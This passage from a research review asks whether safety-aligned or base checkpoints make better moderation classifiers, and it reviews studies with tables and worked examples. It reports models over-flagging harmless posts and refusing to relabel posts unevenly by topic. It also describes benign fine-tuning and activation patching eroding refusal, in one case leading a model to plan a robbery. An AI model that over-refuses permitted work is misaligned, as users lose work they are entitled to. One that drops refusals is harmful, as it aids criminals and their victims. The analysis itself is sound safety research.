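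They tested it on two kinds of toxic exchange. The "offensive" set contains insults, threats and hate speech. In the "specialised" set, the toxicity depends on context, as when a chatbot agrees with a toxic remark or ignores signs that a user may harm themselves. The table shows F1 for both sets and the share of harmless exchanges in the offensive set that each classifier wrongly flagged.

| Classifier | F1, offensive | F1, specialised | False alarms, offensive |
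|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 88.8 | 89.4 | 2.5% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 91.2 | 88.5 | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-Chat 70B | 79.6 | 76.2 | 7.2% |
| Vicuna 13B | 73.7 | 68.5 | 13.4% |
| OPT-IML 30B | 61.4 | 62.9 | 63.0% |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 47.5 | 43.1 | 20.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 71.0 | 78.1 | 0.5% |
| Google's Perspective API | 68.4 | 71.6 | 0.4% |

Cheruvu and colleagues conclude that the method works best with safety-aligned models, since Llama-2-Chat beat the three other instruction-tuned families. That may be right, but those families also differ from Llama 2 in their pretraining and instruction data. A better comparison would test Llama 2's base checkpoint, or a version with instruction tuning but no safety training, on the same question. Alignment also can't explain why the 70-billion-parameter model did so much worse than the smaller versions. Prompt wording was part of the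 problem, since the large model's F1 on the offensive set had a standard deviation of 12 points across the ten wordings that Cheruvu and colleagues averaged over.

The two smaller models' low false-alarm rates also call for some caution. The harmless exchanges all came from PersonaChat, in which paid participants make small talk as invented characters. A model can tell a chat about hobbies from a stream of abuse even if its threshold is poorly placed. The test contained few harmless posts full of alarming words, like the landlord post, so it was unlikely to reveal over-sensitivity.

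### Calling too much harmful

The Bluesky posts are a harder test because they are a random sample of ordinary posts, including swearing and political anger. The researchers judged only 2.7% of them unsafe. All the leading models flagged too many posts when given the full written policy. By the human labels, 45% of the posts that Gemini 3.5 flagged were harmless, compared with 58% for Gemma 4 (one of the two best open models, with Qwen3.5) and 69% for GPT-5.6.

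These percentages make the models look worse than they were, because when almost every post is harmless, a few wrong flags can outnumber the correct ones. Gemma 4 wrongly flagged only 2% to 3% of the harmless posts in the random sample. None of these three models flagged any of the 1,000 posts from verified organisations.

Majumdar and colleagues also show that the prompt strongly affects the threshold for flagging. Models flagged the most when they had only a short definition of each label. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and raised F1 by up to 25%. These rules spell out exceptions, such as allowing crude language that expresses exasperation and doesn't attack anyone. Adding examples could make the results worse. The models wrongly flagged 13.6% of the random posts on average when given typical examples of each violation, and 28.7% when given examples chosen for their similarity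 to the post under review. Across all the settings with examples, 43% of the false alarms were labeled "rude".

The weights were the same in all of these runs, so a good part of the over-flagging comes from models lacking information about Bluesky's threshold, and a better prompt can fix some of it. Safety training may have set the default that a model uses when the prompt is vague, but these experiments can't separate its influence from that of pretraining.

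GPT-5-mini also erred towards calling text hateful in the study by Becker and colleagues, who had it relabel about 7,800 machine-written texts that already had human labels. It called 748 non-hateful texts hateful and only 270 hateful texts non-hateful, giving a recall of 0.918 and a precision of 0.817. TweetHate, a conventional hate-speech classifier, had almost the same F1 on these texts (0.864, against 0.865 for GPT-5-mini) but a higher precision of 0.892. The main difference between the two is that GPT-5-mini called text hateful more readily.

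Guard models both flagged safe posts and missed unsafe ones. With its built-in policy, Llama Guard 4 flagged 15.3% of the posts from verified organisations, all of which human labellers had judged safe, and caught only 53% of the unsafe posts among those Bluesky had moderated. The chat version of Llama 4 Scout, using Bluesky's policy, flagged 2.0% of the organisations' posts and caught 96% of the unsafe moderated posts. A lower threshold can't explain both of Llama Guard's errors, because it would produce more false alarms but fewer misses. The policy was partly responsible. When Majumdar and colleagues gave Llama Guard Bluesky's rules instead, its false alarms on the organisations' posts fell to 4.5%, though it still caught only 61% of the unsafe moderated posts.

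Majumdar and colleagues blame the remaining gap on safety fine-tuning, which they think makes a model hard to steer to a new policy. They treat the chat version of Scout as the model that Llama Guard 4 came from, but Meta built Llama Guard 4 from a cut-down version of the pretrained Scout. The two models therefore differ in size and instruction tuning as well as in safety fine-tuning, and any of these could explain the gap.

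### Differences between groups and topics

In the same relabelling test, GPT-5-mini's F1 varied widely with the group a text was about, which an average does not show. It was 0.754 for texts about Asian people, 0.761 for Black people and 0.771 for non-binary people, but 0.959 for Christians, 0.955 for Mormons and 0.915 for men.

Some of this gap between groups could be an artefact of F1, which tends to be higher where a larger share of the texts is hateful. In the newer dataset that Becker and colleagues generated, that share ranged from about 38% to 53% across the groups. At GPT-5-mini's overall error rates, that difference would change F1 by about 0.05. The observed gap is 0.2, so GPT-5-mini probably does label texts about some groups less accurately. Becker and colleagues had no unaligned version of GPT-5-mini to compare it with, so their results don't establish whether safety training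 is the reason.

Refusals can be uneven in the same way. For each category of target, Im and colleagues divided its share of the refused posts by its share of all posts:

$$R_c = \frac{\text{share of category } c \text{ among refusals}}{\text{share of category } c \text{ in the dataset}}$$

A value of 1 means that models refuse posts about a category in proportion to their share of the dataset. The average over nine models and three datasets was 1.63 for nationality, 1.49 for religion and 1.36 for political ideology, but 0.81 for gender and sex. If 10% of the posts in a dataset were about nationality, they would make up about 16% of the refusals. Toxicity may explain part of this, because the refused posts were generally more toxic than average. These are refusals to rewrite posts, so the exact numbers shouldn't be applied to labelling. Still, a researcher shouldn't just drop refused posts,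 even if there are few of them, because the remaining dataset would contain too few posts about nationality and religion.

A prompt alone can also make a model's labels uneven. Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, gave six models short descriptions of invented people and had them answer a political questionnaire in character. They then had the models label harmful content while playing the characters with the most extreme answers. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but how readily a model called something harmful varied with its character's politics. On a politically targeted task, the models tended to defend their character's side. Labels agreed more between characters of the same ideology, particularly in the larger models.

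Pretraining may also introduce bias. Civelli and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues, who found that models pick up political leanings from their pretraining text and that these leanings affect how they treat different identity groups in later tasks. A base checkpoint may therefore be just as uneven as a chat model, though in a different pattern. Using a base checkpoint avoids any bias that alignment added, but not bias from pretraining.

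To find out how much alignment adds, a researcher could take a model with public checkpoints from every training stage, such as Olmo 3 or Apertus 1.5, and have each checkpoint label the same hateful and harmless posts about each group. A forced choice between "Yes" and "No" would keep refusals out of the comparison, and a few worked examples in the prompt would help the base checkpoint answer. If false alarms on posts about religion rose sharply between two checkpoints, the training between them would be the likely cause. The researcher would still need a version trained without the safety examples, like the one in the Tulu 3 experiment, to tell whether safety alignment or ordinary instruction tuning was responsible.

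## Is the ability to recognise harmful text learned in pretraining or in alignment?

A model's written labels are only an indirect measure of what it has learned about harmful text, because they also depend on the prompt and on whether the model will answer. Researchers can examine its internal states instead. If a base checkpoint's states for hateful posts already differ consistently from its states for harmless ones, a classification head could use that difference without alignment, and starting from an instruct checkpoint would add little. If the difference appears only after alignment, a classifier built on an instruct checkpoint has an advantage before fine-tuning begins, and its score shouldn't be credited entirely to the labels used in fine-tuning.

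Most of the evidence points to pretraining, although alignment may make the distinction somewhat clearer.

### How a probe works and what it can show

To train a probe, a researcher runs labelled prompts through a frozen model, saves the internal state at one layer and one position for each prompt, and fits a simple classifier, usually logistic regression, to those states. Logistic regression does nearly the same calculation as a classification head, but training a probe never changes the model's own layers, so a good score has to come from information the states already contained.

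High probe accuracy shows that a simple classifier can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. It doesn't show that the model uses the difference, or that the difference is harmfulness. If the harmful prompts in a test are mostly about bombs and the harmless ones are about cooking, a probe can succeed by detecting the subject. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) cites work by Wang and colleagues in which probes for malicious prompts relied on trigger words and instructional phrasing. Classifiers that only counted words did just as well.

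Tsatsos therefore used XSTest, whose 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words. For example, "How can I kill a Python process?" is safe, but "How can I kill a person?" is not. The probes had to classify types of prompt that were missing from their training data. On four base models they reached an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. So base models' states contain information about harm that a simple analysis of the wording misses.

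That information is fairly rough, however. On prompts from OR-Bench, another benchmark, the same probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so they partly detect the appearance of harm.

### Comparing base and aligned versions

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, compared base and chat models from five families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The malicious questions came from three safety benchmarks, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the normal ones. For every layer, they trained two weak classifiers to tell malicious questions from normal ones using the state at the last position. One was a linear support vector machine, and the other was a neural network with a single layer of 100 neurons. Accuracy was close to chance before the first layer,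 approached 80% after it, and exceeded 95% a few layers later. The classifiers did about as well on base models as on chat models.

This test was probably too easy to reveal a small effect of alignment, because both kinds of model score close to 100%. The malicious and normal questions also came from different writers, so the classifiers may have picked up on style. The chance-level result before the first layer doesn't rule that out, because at that stage the state at the last position contains only the last token, which may be just a question mark.

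To see what alignment changes, Zhou and colleagues also applied the output layer to states from the middle of the network, which shows roughly what word the model would produce if it stopped there. In the chat version of Llama-2-7B, the middle layers produced words with a positive tone for normal questions and a negative tone for malicious ones. The base version produced similar neutral words, such as "answer", for both. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn to distinguish the two kinds of question in pretraining, and that alignment links this distinction to a helpful answer or a refusal.

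Replacing one middle-layer state for a malicious question with states from normal questions raised the share of malicious questions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with from 0.2% to 23.6%. This is some evidence that the middle layers link malicious questions to refusal, but the replacement removes everything the state held about the question, not just that link.

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, ran a larger comparison, with 18 pairs of base and instruct checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They used JailbreakBench, which matches each harmful prompt with a harmless one of similar structure, so differences in style were less likely to distort the results. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, and an MLP part, which processes the result at each position. Both parts add an update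 to the model's internal state, and the researchers trained probes on these updates to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes' AUC, averaged over layers, did not systematically rise from base to instruct checkpoints, and for the MLP updates it tended to fall.

What did rise was the tendency to refuse. Weng and colleagues measured how strongly a state favours words that begin refusals, such as "Sorry" and "cannot", over words that begin helpful answers, such as "Sure" and "Here". Their score is equivalent to

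$$\text{RES} = \log \frac{P(\text{refusal words})}{P(\text{compliance words})}$$

If the refusal words have a combined probability of 0.70 and the compliance words 0.10, the score is about 1.9. The next step was to calculate how much more each update raised this score for harmful prompts than for harmless ones, and to add up the results over all layers. The total for the MLP updates was higher in the instruct checkpoint in all 18 pairs, and again in all six pairs retested with identical plain text for both checkpoints. In Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, it went from 1.1 to 6.2.

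That retest did not cover the probes. In the main comparison, the instruct models received each prompt in a chat template and were measured at the end of the template, while the base models were measured at the end of the plain prompt. This difference in position could have hidden a small improvement in the instruct models.

Tsatsos avoided this problem by giving every model the same raw text and averaging the states over the last eight tokens. The table shows the AUC on XSTest for a probe trained on the base model, the same probe applied unchanged to the instruct model, and a new probe trained on the instruct model.

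| Base model | Base probe on base model | Same probe on instruct model | New probe on instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 |

The probes trained on base models worked about as well on the instruct models as on the base models, so the two versions must represent harmfulness in a similar way. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (Shrivastava and Holtzman, 2025) reports a similar but weaker result for knowledge that chat models refuse to state, with probes trained on base models sometimes working on the instruct versions.

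The last column of the table is the most relevant to a moderation classifier, because fine-tuning trains a new head for whichever checkpoint the researcher chose. The new probes on instruct models scored 0.016 to 0.052 higher than the base probes did on base models. With only 450 prompts, each difference is uncertain, but all four favour the instruct models. This is the best evidence that starting from an instruct checkpoint gives a small advantage.

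Some of the improvement in instruct models may come from further training in general rather than from safety alignment. Tsatsos also tested versions of the four base models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on examples curated with its reasoning model, R1. New probes on those versions scored 0.003 to 0.026 higher than the probes on the base models.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, present evidence that instruct models represent whether a text is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. If a model represented the two as the same thing, a classifier built on it would inherit the model's mistakes about what to refuse.

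They compared states at two positions. A chat model's input is the user's instruction followed by a few template tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn. At the last token of the instruction, the states clustered by whether the instruction was harmful. At the last token of the template, they clustered by whether the model went on to refuse. The state for a harmful instruction that the model accepted was close to those for harmless instructions there.

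Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the two signals have different effects. They computed a "harmfulness direction" by subtracting the model's average state for harmless instructions from its average state for harmful ones. They gave the model a harmless instruction followed by the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" When they added the harmfulness direction to the model's states while it processed the instruction, its answer changed from "No" to "Certainly". When they added a refusal direction instead, it generally kept answering "No".

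The result for the harmfulness direction is more convincing, because "Certainly" is the opposite of how a refusal starts. The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because a push towards refusal might produce "No" whether or not the model's assessment of the instruction changed.

The harmfulness signal can be useful for moderation. Zhao and colleagues built a detector that classifies an instruction by the cluster its state falls in. On harmful prompts that use persuasion to get around safety training, the detector built on Qwen2 classified 75% correctly, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. They tested only instruct models, so their results don't show that the signal came from alignment, and the probes on base models suggest that much of it was present before alignment.

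The separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions may also depend on how a developer aligns the model. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the two to make a model safer. A classifier built on such a checkpoint might be less able to use one without the other.

The position of the state matters a lot in practice. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained probes at both positions in eight chat models and tested them on requests from new sources. The table gives the range of results across the models.

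| Position of the probe | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless but alarming requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 27–51% | 1–6% |
| Last token of the template | 97–99% | 47–83% |

At the end of the template, the probes flagged many of the harmless requests that aligned models also tend to refuse. A classification head normally uses the state at the final position, so if a researcher fine-tunes an instruct checkpoint with its chat template, the head starts from a state that largely reflects the model's tendency to refuse. With raw text, the head starts from a state closer to the content. Training on labels can correct for either. But comparing a base checkpoint on raw text with an instruct checkpoint on templated text changes both the training history and the position the head uses.

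### Do these representations survive fine-tuning?

Any head start from alignment matters only if it survives the training that turns the model into a classifier. To study this, Cao and colleagues made 138 versions of their eight chat models by fine-tuning them on ordinary data (general instructions, programming tasks, school mathematics and medical questions). Most runs used LoRA and 1,600 examples, and 18 changed all the weights. They trained their probes on each original chat model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions.

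To compare models whose AUC was always near 1, they measured how far apart the probe's scores for the two groups were:

$$d' = \frac{\text{mean score for harmful} - \text{mean score for harmless}}{\text{standard deviation within the groups}}$$

A fine-tuned model with half the original $d'$ has kept 50% of the separation.

Fine-tuning weakened refusal in 84 of the 138 models. Cao and colleagues count refusal as weakened when compliance with harmful requests rises by at least 10 percentage points. Yet at the last token of the request, the separation stayed between 97% and 113% of its original value in every model, including a version of Ministral-8B that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the last token of the template, the models with weakened refusal kept a median of only 38% of the separation, and the others kept a median of 87%.

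One of their examples is a request to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for instructions on robbing a bank. On a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful one is 1, the request scored 1.02 at the end of the template. After fine-tuning on general instructions, its score there fell to 0.52 and the model began to plan the robbery. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the score was 1.01 and the model still refused.

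The probes' results at the end of the request were near-perfect partly because the harmful and harmless requests came from different datasets, which made them easier to tell apart. On requests from new sources, the probes were less accurate even before fine-tuning, and the models with weakened refusal kept a median of 84% of the separation between harmful and harmless requests. Even so, the models' representation of harmfulness weakened much less than their tendency to refuse. Zhao and colleagues report a similar result for models they deliberately retrained to accept harmful instructions.

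Guard models may be more fragile. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 general instructions and measured how well their internal states separated harmful from harmless prompts before and after. The measure was the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the spread within the groups. This ratio fell from 0.62 to 0.47 in Llama Guard 3. In WildGuard it rose from 0.97 to 1.01, although the model refused far fewer harmful prompts. In IBM's Granite Guardian it fell to zero, and the model's refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 85% to 0%.

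Hossain and colleagues argue that guard models concentrate the distinction between harmful and harmless text in a few directions, which makes it easy to destroy, but their evidence is thin. They tested only 38 different harmful prompts and 20 harmless ones, and only one of the three models collapsed. After fine-tuning, Granite Guardian's outputs were also incoherent, and a distance of exactly zero between the group averages suggests that the model was completely broken. Their main results come from the last layer and the last token, whereas Cao and colleagues found the distinction best preserved at the end of the request.

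Neither group fine-tuned on moderation labels. Doing so trains a model to tell harmful text from harmless text, so it should be less likely to erase that distinction than fine-tuning on mathematics exercises. A researcher who starts from an instruct checkpoint therefore can't assume that fine-tuning removes whatever alignment contributed.

### A conflicting report on Alpaca-7B

Other researchers reported in 2024 that harmful and harmless instructions were inseparable in the internal states of Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-tuned model with little safety alignment. If so, safety alignment might create the distinction. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the two findings come from different models, prompts and methods, so both could be correct.

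The Alpaca result rests on a two-dimensional plot, which can hide a difference that a probe would easily detect. For example, a model's states might vary most along two directions that reflect a prompt's length and subject, with a standard deviation of 10 in each. Harmful and harmless prompts might differ only along a third direction, where their averages are 4 apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1. A plot of the first two directions would show the two groups mixed together, even though a probe using the third would separate them with an AUC of 0.998.

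The token position the states came from could also explain the result. If the plot used states from the end of the prompt template, it would mostly show whether the model was about to refuse. A model that seldom refuses would have overlapping groups at that position, even if it represented harmfulness clearly a few tokens earlier.

Alpaca-7B isn't a base checkpoint, either. If base models already separate the two kinds of instruction, Alpaca's instruction tuning would have had to destroy the distinction. Cao and colleagues' experiments make this unlikely, because the distinction remained in every model they fine-tuned on Alpaca-7B's instruction data. However, their models had already been through safety alignment, and their training runs were short. Training probes on Alpaca-7B and on the original LLaMA model it came from, with the same prompts and at both positions, would settle the matter.

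### From harmful requests to hateful posts

All of these probes separate harmful requests from harmless ones, so the results are weaker evidence about classifiers for social-media posts than about guard models that screen prompts.

Alignment may well give less of a head start on posts, because safety training consists mostly of requests and answers. Pretraining data includes many hateful posts and the replies they drew, and representing which posts are hateful could help a model predict those replies. Some developers also put instruction and safety data into pretraining, so a base checkpoint's ability to distinguish hateful posts may not come entirely from ordinary web text. Testing whether the head start is smaller for posts would require pairs built like the XSTest prompts. For example, a post that calls immigrants vermin could be paired with one that reports a landlord calling them that,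 and the base and aligned checkpoints would receive the same raw text.

Even if the base checkpoint clearly distinguished harmful from harmless text, the labels would still add information, because the threshold for "harmful" varies between datasets. Tsatsos set each base probe's threshold to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. At the same thresholds, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench. A model can learn a moderation dataset's threshold only from the dataset's labels or from a description of the policy.

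## How can the starting checkpoint distort a measured gain?

Fine-tuning on a moderation dataset teaches a model where that dataset's threshold lies, but it can also teach simpler things, such as answering "Yes" or "No" instead of continuing the thread. A base checkpoint has to learn both, while an instruct checkpoint can already answer questions, so the same labels will seem to improve it less. Alignment can therefore change the size of a gain without changing how good the final classifier is.

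### Four scores

Suppose a researcher tests the base and instruct checkpoints of one model on the same posts, first with a prompt alone and then after fine-tuning each checkpoint on the same labels. Call the prompt-only scores $Z_B$ (base) and $Z_I$ (instruct), and the fine-tuned scores $F_B$ and $F_I$. The values in this example are invented F1 scores, multiplied by 100.

| | Untuned | Fine-tuned |
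|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | $Z_B$ = 40 | $F_B$ = 86 |
| Instruct checkpoint | $Z_I$ = 70 | $F_I$ = 87 |

A paper could report any of several differences between these scores:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain within the base checkpoint | $F_B - Z_B$ | 46 |
| Gain within the instruct checkpoint | $F_I - Z_I$ | 17 |
| Mixed comparison | $F_B - Z_I$ | 16 |
| Final-score difference | $F_I - F_B$ | 1 |
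| Interaction | $(F_I - Z_I) - (F_B - Z_B)$ | −29 |

The same labels seem to be worth 46 points in one checkpoint and 17 in the other, although the two finished classifiers are almost equally good. The interaction measures this disagreement, and rearranging it shows where the disagreement comes from:

$$(F_I - Z_I) - (F_B - Z_B) = (F_I - F_B) - (Z_I - Z_B) = 1 - 30$$

Nearly all of the difference between the two checkpoints' gains comes from their untuned scores. The instruct checkpoint may have gained less partly because it started only 30 points below a perfect score and had less room to improve. But it also gained less relative to that room. Fine-tuning closed 77% of the distance to 100 for the base checkpoint and 57% for the instruct checkpoint.

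The argument for base checkpoints is correct about the final score, $F_B$, because alignment can't contribute to the score of a model that has had none. But the argument is about gains, and $F_B - Z_B$ includes everything the base checkpoint lacked when it was first tested. Some of the 46 points may come from learning which posts the annotators called hateful and some from learning that the expected output is a single word, and starting from the base checkpoint doesn't separate the two.

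Someone deciding whether to pay for labels would probably want the mixed comparison or the gain within the instruct checkpoint, because without labels they would prompt a chat model, not a base model. These two quantities are closely related:

$$F_B - Z_I = (F_I - Z_I) - (F_I - F_B)$$

If both starting points lead to nearly the same final score, the mixed comparison estimates the instruct checkpoint's gain well, but otherwise it can mislead. For example, the base checkpoint might reach 65 with only a few hundred labels. The mixed comparison would then show a gain of −5, even though fine-tuning had raised the base checkpoint's score by 25 points.

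### Why untuned scores are unstable

Real gaps between untuned scores can be substantial, even if they are smaller than the 30 points in the example. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) compares the base and instruct versions of Dream-7B, a model that fills in missing tokens instead of writing from left to right, using the same prompts and no fine-tuning. On Jigsaw Toxic, a set of abusive comments that can each have several labels, the base version had a micro-F1 of 22.7 and the instruct version 39.5. (Micro-F1 pools the decisions on all labels before computing F1.) A paper that fine-tuned Dream-7B to a score of 60 on this dataset could report a gain of 37.3 points or 20.5, depending on which version it used for comparison.

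On two of the other five datasets, which cover European legislation and scientific abstracts, the instruct version scored about two points lower than the base version. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, report a much larger reversal on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. When they asked for step-by-step reasoning without giving worked examples, base models consistently beat their instruct versions, by up to 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The instruct models caught up only when the prompt included worked examples. Mathematics is very different from moderation, but the result shows that the sign of $Z_I - Z_B$ can depend on the prompt.

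The prompt can also change the measured gain when the baseline model stays the same. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested OpenAI's GPT-5-nano on their five-class patent task with three prompts. It scored 0.583 when asked directly, 0.675 with five worked examples and 0.323 when asked to reason briefly before answering. A fine-tuned classifier with a score of 0.860 therefore leads by 0.185 to 0.537, depending on the prompt.

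Yousefiramandi and Cooney's results for a small open model include a mixed comparison of the kind defined above. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 0.21 by prompt alone, about what guessing would give if the five classes were equally common. The classifier fine-tuned from the base version, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 0.860. They conclude that supervised training, not better prompting, closes the gap to older fine-tuned classifiers. For practical purposes this may well be right, since adding five worked examples to the prompt lowered the small model's score to 0.15. But GPT-5 scored 0.797 with the direct prompt, so the prompt contained enough information to do the task fairly well. Much of the 0.65 difference may come from the small model's trouble with the instructions or the answer format, which training on a few labelled examples might have fixed.

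### How refusals change the gain

If the untuned model refuses to label some texts, how the researcher scores those refusals can greatly change the measured gain. In another invented example, 500 of 1,000 texts are harmful. If forced to choose between "Yes" and "No", the untuned model would flag 450 of the harmful texts and 50 of the harmless ones. But when it writes its own answers, it refuses to label 100 of those 450 harmful texts. The fine-tuned classifier never refuses and has an F1 of 91.0.

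| A refusal counts as | Harmful texts caught | Harmful texts missed | False alarms | Untuned F1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" | 350 | 150 | 50 | 77.8 | 13.2 |
| Nothing (the text is dropped) | 350 | 50 | 50 | 87.5 | 3.5 |
| "Harmful" | 450 | 50 | 50 | 90.0 | 1.0 |

A paper could thus report that fine-tuning added 13 points or only one, using the same two models and the same texts. Most of the 13 points would come from stopping the refusals, which is a real improvement for a platform that publishes every post its classifier doesn't flag. But it isn't evidence that the model learned to recognise harm from the labels, because the untuned model could already do that when forced to choose.

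If the researcher drops the refused texts, the untuned model's score covers 900 texts and the fine-tuned model's score covers 1,000, so the researcher should rescore the fine-tuned model on the same 900. That comparison still excludes the refused texts, which may be the most extreme ones.

Counting refusals as "harmful" seems to favor the untuned model here only because that model refused no harmless texts. Suppose it also refuses 100 harmless texts that it would otherwise have labeled harmless. Those refusals count as false alarms, and F1 falls from 90.0 to 81.8. The other two rows don't change. If every refusal in this scenario is counted as wrong, whatever the correct label, F1 is 70.0 and the gain is 21.0.

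Current open models rarely refuse to label posts, so an effect this large is unlikely with them. But other unusable answers cause the same problem, and a base checkpoint that continues the thread instead of answering will produce many of them. Yousefiramandi and Cooney counted an answer as wrong if their program couldn't parse it. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B three times on a patent task with several labels per text, changing only the answer format. F1 was 0.262 with single-letter codes, 0.277 with full label names and 0.838 with a machine-readable list. They attributed the low scores to answers the program couldn't parse. So even a fine-tuned model's score can depend heavily on how researchers treat unusable answers.

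### What Girón and colleagues compared

Girón and colleagues compared their fine-tuned classifiers with two methods that leave the language model's weights unchanged. The zero-shot baseline asks an instruct model directly whether a text is hate speech. Their own method, xList-Hate, asks the model ten yes-or-no questions and feeds the answers to a decision tree, a short sequence of branches learned from labelled posts.

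The table gives the AUC on Measuring Hate Speech, the largest of the five datasets, for trees and classifiers trained on that dataset's own labels.

| Model | Zero-shot | Ten questions and a tree | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned minus zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.599 | 0.642 | 0.894 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3B | 0.691 | 0.825 | 0.909 | 0.218 |
| Gemma 4B | 0.671 | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.236 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.696 | 0.838 | 0.908 | 0.212 |
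| Llama 8B | 0.648 | 0.780 | 0.911 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 12B | 0.696 | 0.842 | 0.914 | 0.218 |
| Mistral 24B | 0.686 | 0.842 | 0.912 | 0.226 |
| Gemma 27B | 0.679 | 0.846 | 0.913 | 0.234 |
| BERT | – | – | 0.869 | – |

The eight fine-tuned language models score within 0.020 of each other, while their zero-shot scores differ by up to 0.097. The differences in the last column therefore mostly reflect the zero-shot scores. Llama 8B seems to gain more than Llama 3B, but its zero-shot score is suspiciously low for its size. Its zero-shot run used weights compressed to 4 bits, and Girón and colleagues suspect that this compression hurt another of the model's results. They describe using compressed weights in fine-tuning only for models above 8 billion parameters, so Llama 8B's weights may have been more precise in the fine-tuned run than in the zero-shot run.

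It is unclear which of the four scores the fine-tuned column contains. The paper says that fine-tuning began from base checkpoints, but it lists only instruct checkpoints, even in its table of fine-tuning times. The researchers may just have reused the prompted models' names as row labels in that table. If so, the last column is the mixed comparison, $F_B - Z_I$. If they fine-tuned the instruct checkpoints, it is $F_I - Z_I$, and alignment could have contributed to the final scores after all.

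If fine-tuning did start from base checkpoints, prior alignment probably makes the measured gains look smaller. Instruction tuning should help a model answer a direct question about hate speech, so a base checkpoint would probably have scored below 0.696 before fine-tuning, which would have made the gain larger.

The change of read-out, the way a score is obtained from the model, is a more serious problem. In the zero-shot case, the model first writes a justification, and the score is the share of probability it then puts on "Yes". A model that has just written that a post dehumanises immigrants will put nearly all the probability on "Yes", so most scores are probably close to 0 or 1. A classification head gives a graded score, which tends to raise AUC. In the example of 100 posts at the beginning of this report, the classifier caught 80% of the hateful posts and passed 90% of the harmless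 ones, with an AUC of 0.90. Replacing its graded scores with its yes-or-no decisions would lower the AUC to 0.85, the average of those two percentages, without changing any decision.

The ten-question results also suggest that the zero-shot baseline understates what the instruct checkpoints could do. For the seven models with at least 3 billion parameters, the questions and the tree together closed 50% to 71% of the gap between the zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. The tree learned from labels, and the ten prompts contained worked examples that the direct question lacked. But the tree's only input was ten yes-or-no answers per post, so the language model must already have been making most of the relevant distinctions.

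### What the BERT result suggests

BERT is a useful comparison because it had no instruction tuning or safety alignment. After fine-tuning on Measuring Hate Speech, it scored 0.869, only 0.039 below Mistral 7B. A much smaller model can therefore come close to Mistral's score on this dataset with ordinary pretraining and labeled data, which makes it more plausible that alignment isn't needed for a score of about 0.9. This doesn't prove that alignment contributed nothing to Mistral's score, because the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining data. Any of these differences could explain the 0.039 gap or hide a contribution from alignment.

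When fine-tuned on one dataset and tested on others, BERT does much worse than Mistral 7B. Girón and colleagues also tested the classifiers trained on Measuring Hate Speech on their four other datasets, where BERT's AUC averaged 0.742 and Mistral's averaged 0.890. Mistral's instruct model averaged 0.777 with prompting alone, so even after fine-tuning, BERT was worse at recognising hate speech in these datasets than an untuned instruct model. Mistral's earlier training or its size must help, but only comparing classifiers fine-tuned from its instruct and base checkpoints could show whether alignment contributes.

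These tests across datasets can also serve as a rough control for the change of read-out. A model fine-tuned on Stormfront, a set of posts from a white supremacist forum, has the same kind of head as one fine-tuned on Measuring Hate Speech and has practised separating hateful posts from others. But it hasn't learned Measuring Hate Speech's definition of hate. If the head and general practice explained the whole gain on Measuring Hate Speech, training on Stormfront should produce the same gain.

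The new head produces only part of the gain. Averaged over the eight language models, fine-tuning on Measuring Hate Speech raised the AUC on that dataset by 0.238 over zero-shot, while fine-tuning on HateXplain raised it by 0.114 and fine-tuning on Stormfront by 0.083. So about a third to a half of the gain didn't require the dataset's own labels. For Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on Stormfront added only 0.010. The one-third-to-one-half estimate is rough, because training on a narrow forum may have damaged some of the models' existing knowledge, which would hide part of the new head's benefit. Still, it is fairly good evidence that the dataset's own labels account for a large share of the gain on Measuring Hate Speech, whatever the starting checkpoint.

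### Controls that would isolate the labels

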